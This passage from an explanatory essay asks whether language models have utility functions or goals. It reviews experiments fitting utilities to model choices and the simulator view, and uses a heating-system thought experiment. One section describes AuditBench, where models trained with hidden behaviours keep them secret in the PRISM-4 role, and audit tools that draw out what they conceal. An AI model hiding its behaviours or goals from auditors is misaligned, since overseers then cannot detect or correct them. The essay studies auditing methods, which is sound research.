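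Larger models also did better on other tests. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns lotteries, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes as models got larger. Utilities that probes read from a large model's activations also predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the activations contain information about utility, but not that the model uses it to choose. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan, and Mazeika and colleagues' probe results don't include a test of whether changing the activations changes the choice.

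It is reasonable to doubt how stable these preferences are, partly because models may respond to the layout of a question. If a model always answers "A", its choices average out at 50% when the options are shown in both orders, and the method records this habit as indifference. This can't explain much of the result for GPT-4o, whose average preference was about 90% for one outcome or the other, but it may matter for smaller models.

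Results also depend on how researchers ask. Models that denied valuing one group's lives above another's when asked outright made choices between pairs that implied such a ranking. Either the denials or the choices might better predict what a model does when it has a real decision to make. Mazeika and colleagues also tried an intermediate method. They asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and checked whether the model picked the option with the highest utility. Larger models did so more often, and Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, scored only 36.6%.

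Further training can change the preferences too. The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly and trained the same small model to answer as the assembly would. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They see this as a way to control a model's utilities. Because training can change preferences, the fitted function describes one version of a model, and a designer who wants it to last has to know how later training will affect it.

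One of their own experiments gives the strongest reason for caution. They had a single network, Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions about 150 policy proposals as various American politicians would, and it produced a different set of utilities for each politician. If a utility function that fits the answers is enough to show that the network has those values, this network has the values of both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump.

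### Whose goal is it?

At least four things could have the goal: the network, the character it portrays, a single running conversation, or the program that calls the network and acts on its replies. People disagree about which to examine.

In an online discussion titled *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, one participant answered that a language model's utility function is simple and explicit, because the model tries to find the most likely next word. Others replied that this is the training signal. The network's parameters are frozen once it is deployed, so its score on that objective can't affect anything it writes. This is Hubinger's distinction again, and the reply seems right, though it leaves open whether the network has learned a goal of its own.

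Another participant preferred to call the network a simulator, following an essay by the writer janus. A network can write a story about a ruthless detective without being ruthless or wanting to solve a crime. On this view, the goals belong to the characters, and the network isn't well described as having a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues disagree and treat the coherent preferences as the models' own values.

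Their experiment can rule out the individual conversation as one of the four candidates, because they sampled the answers independently and a pattern that runs through thousands of answers can't belong to any one conversation. The pattern could belong to the network or to the helpful assistant character that the network portrays by default. The experiment with the politicians suggests that the character matters a great deal. To separate the two, one could fit utilities to the same network in many unrelated roles and look for preferences that all the roles share.

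*AuditBench* raises the same issue. Its models learned their behaviours as PRISM-4, and the opening instructions in every audit told the model that it was PRISM-4. A successful investigator has therefore learned about the network in that role. Two of the best tools took the network out of the role, one by having it write the user's side of the conversation and the other by having it continue plain text with no roles. These tools sometimes revealed what the network wouldn't disclose as PRISM-4, so the secrecy seems to belong to the character more than to the network.

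The heating system can show how the candidates differ. Suppose a manufacturer installs a small program in each house, and every program calls the same language model. Each morning the program starts a new conversation by describing a character, a careful caretaker called Ember, and stating a target of 20°C from the house's settings. It then sends the model the sensor readings and the owner's messages, and operates the valve according to the model's replies. The table shows what temperature the system would aim for after various changes, if the model follows its instructions.

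| Change made this evening | This house tonight | This house tomorrow | Other houses tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20°C | 20°C | 20°C |
| The owner types "22°C tonight, please" | 22°C | 20°C | 20°C |
| The owner changes the program's stored target to 22°C | 20°C | 22°C | 20°C |
| The manufacturer rewrites Ember to aim one degree below the target | 20°C | 19°C | 19°C |
| Engineers swap in a network trained to aim for 18°C whatever the instructions | 18°C | 18°C | 18°C |

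Each change alters a goal that could fairly be called the system's, but some changes affect more of its behavior than others. The target of 22°C for one evening is part of the conversation and disappears when the conversation ends. The usual 20°C is in the program's settings, so an engineer wouldn't find it by searching the network's parameters. The network generally tends to follow its instructions, so the same network can keep one house at 20°C and another at 17°C.

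Similarly, the Sokoban network's plan to push a particular box left exists only in its activations during a single game, while the parameters that extend paths and erase blocked ones are the same in every game. Hubinger and colleagues attribute the learned goal to the network as a whole, not to a smaller agent hidden inside it. This works well for a network that has one task and plays the same role in every game. A language model may instead contain a way of adopting whatever goals its instructions describe.

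The calling program can also do some of the maximising itself. Suppose the heating program asks the model for ten different plans, works out the temperature each would produce, and carries out the one closest to 20°C. The whole system then maximises U quite well, even if the model has no preference among temperatures and an audit of the model finds nothing. The investigator in *AuditBench* was also a model combined with a program. The program kept prompting Claude Haiku 4.5 to continue until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then asked it for its ten guesses. The same model succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool, so the program around it supplied the persistence and much of the skill.
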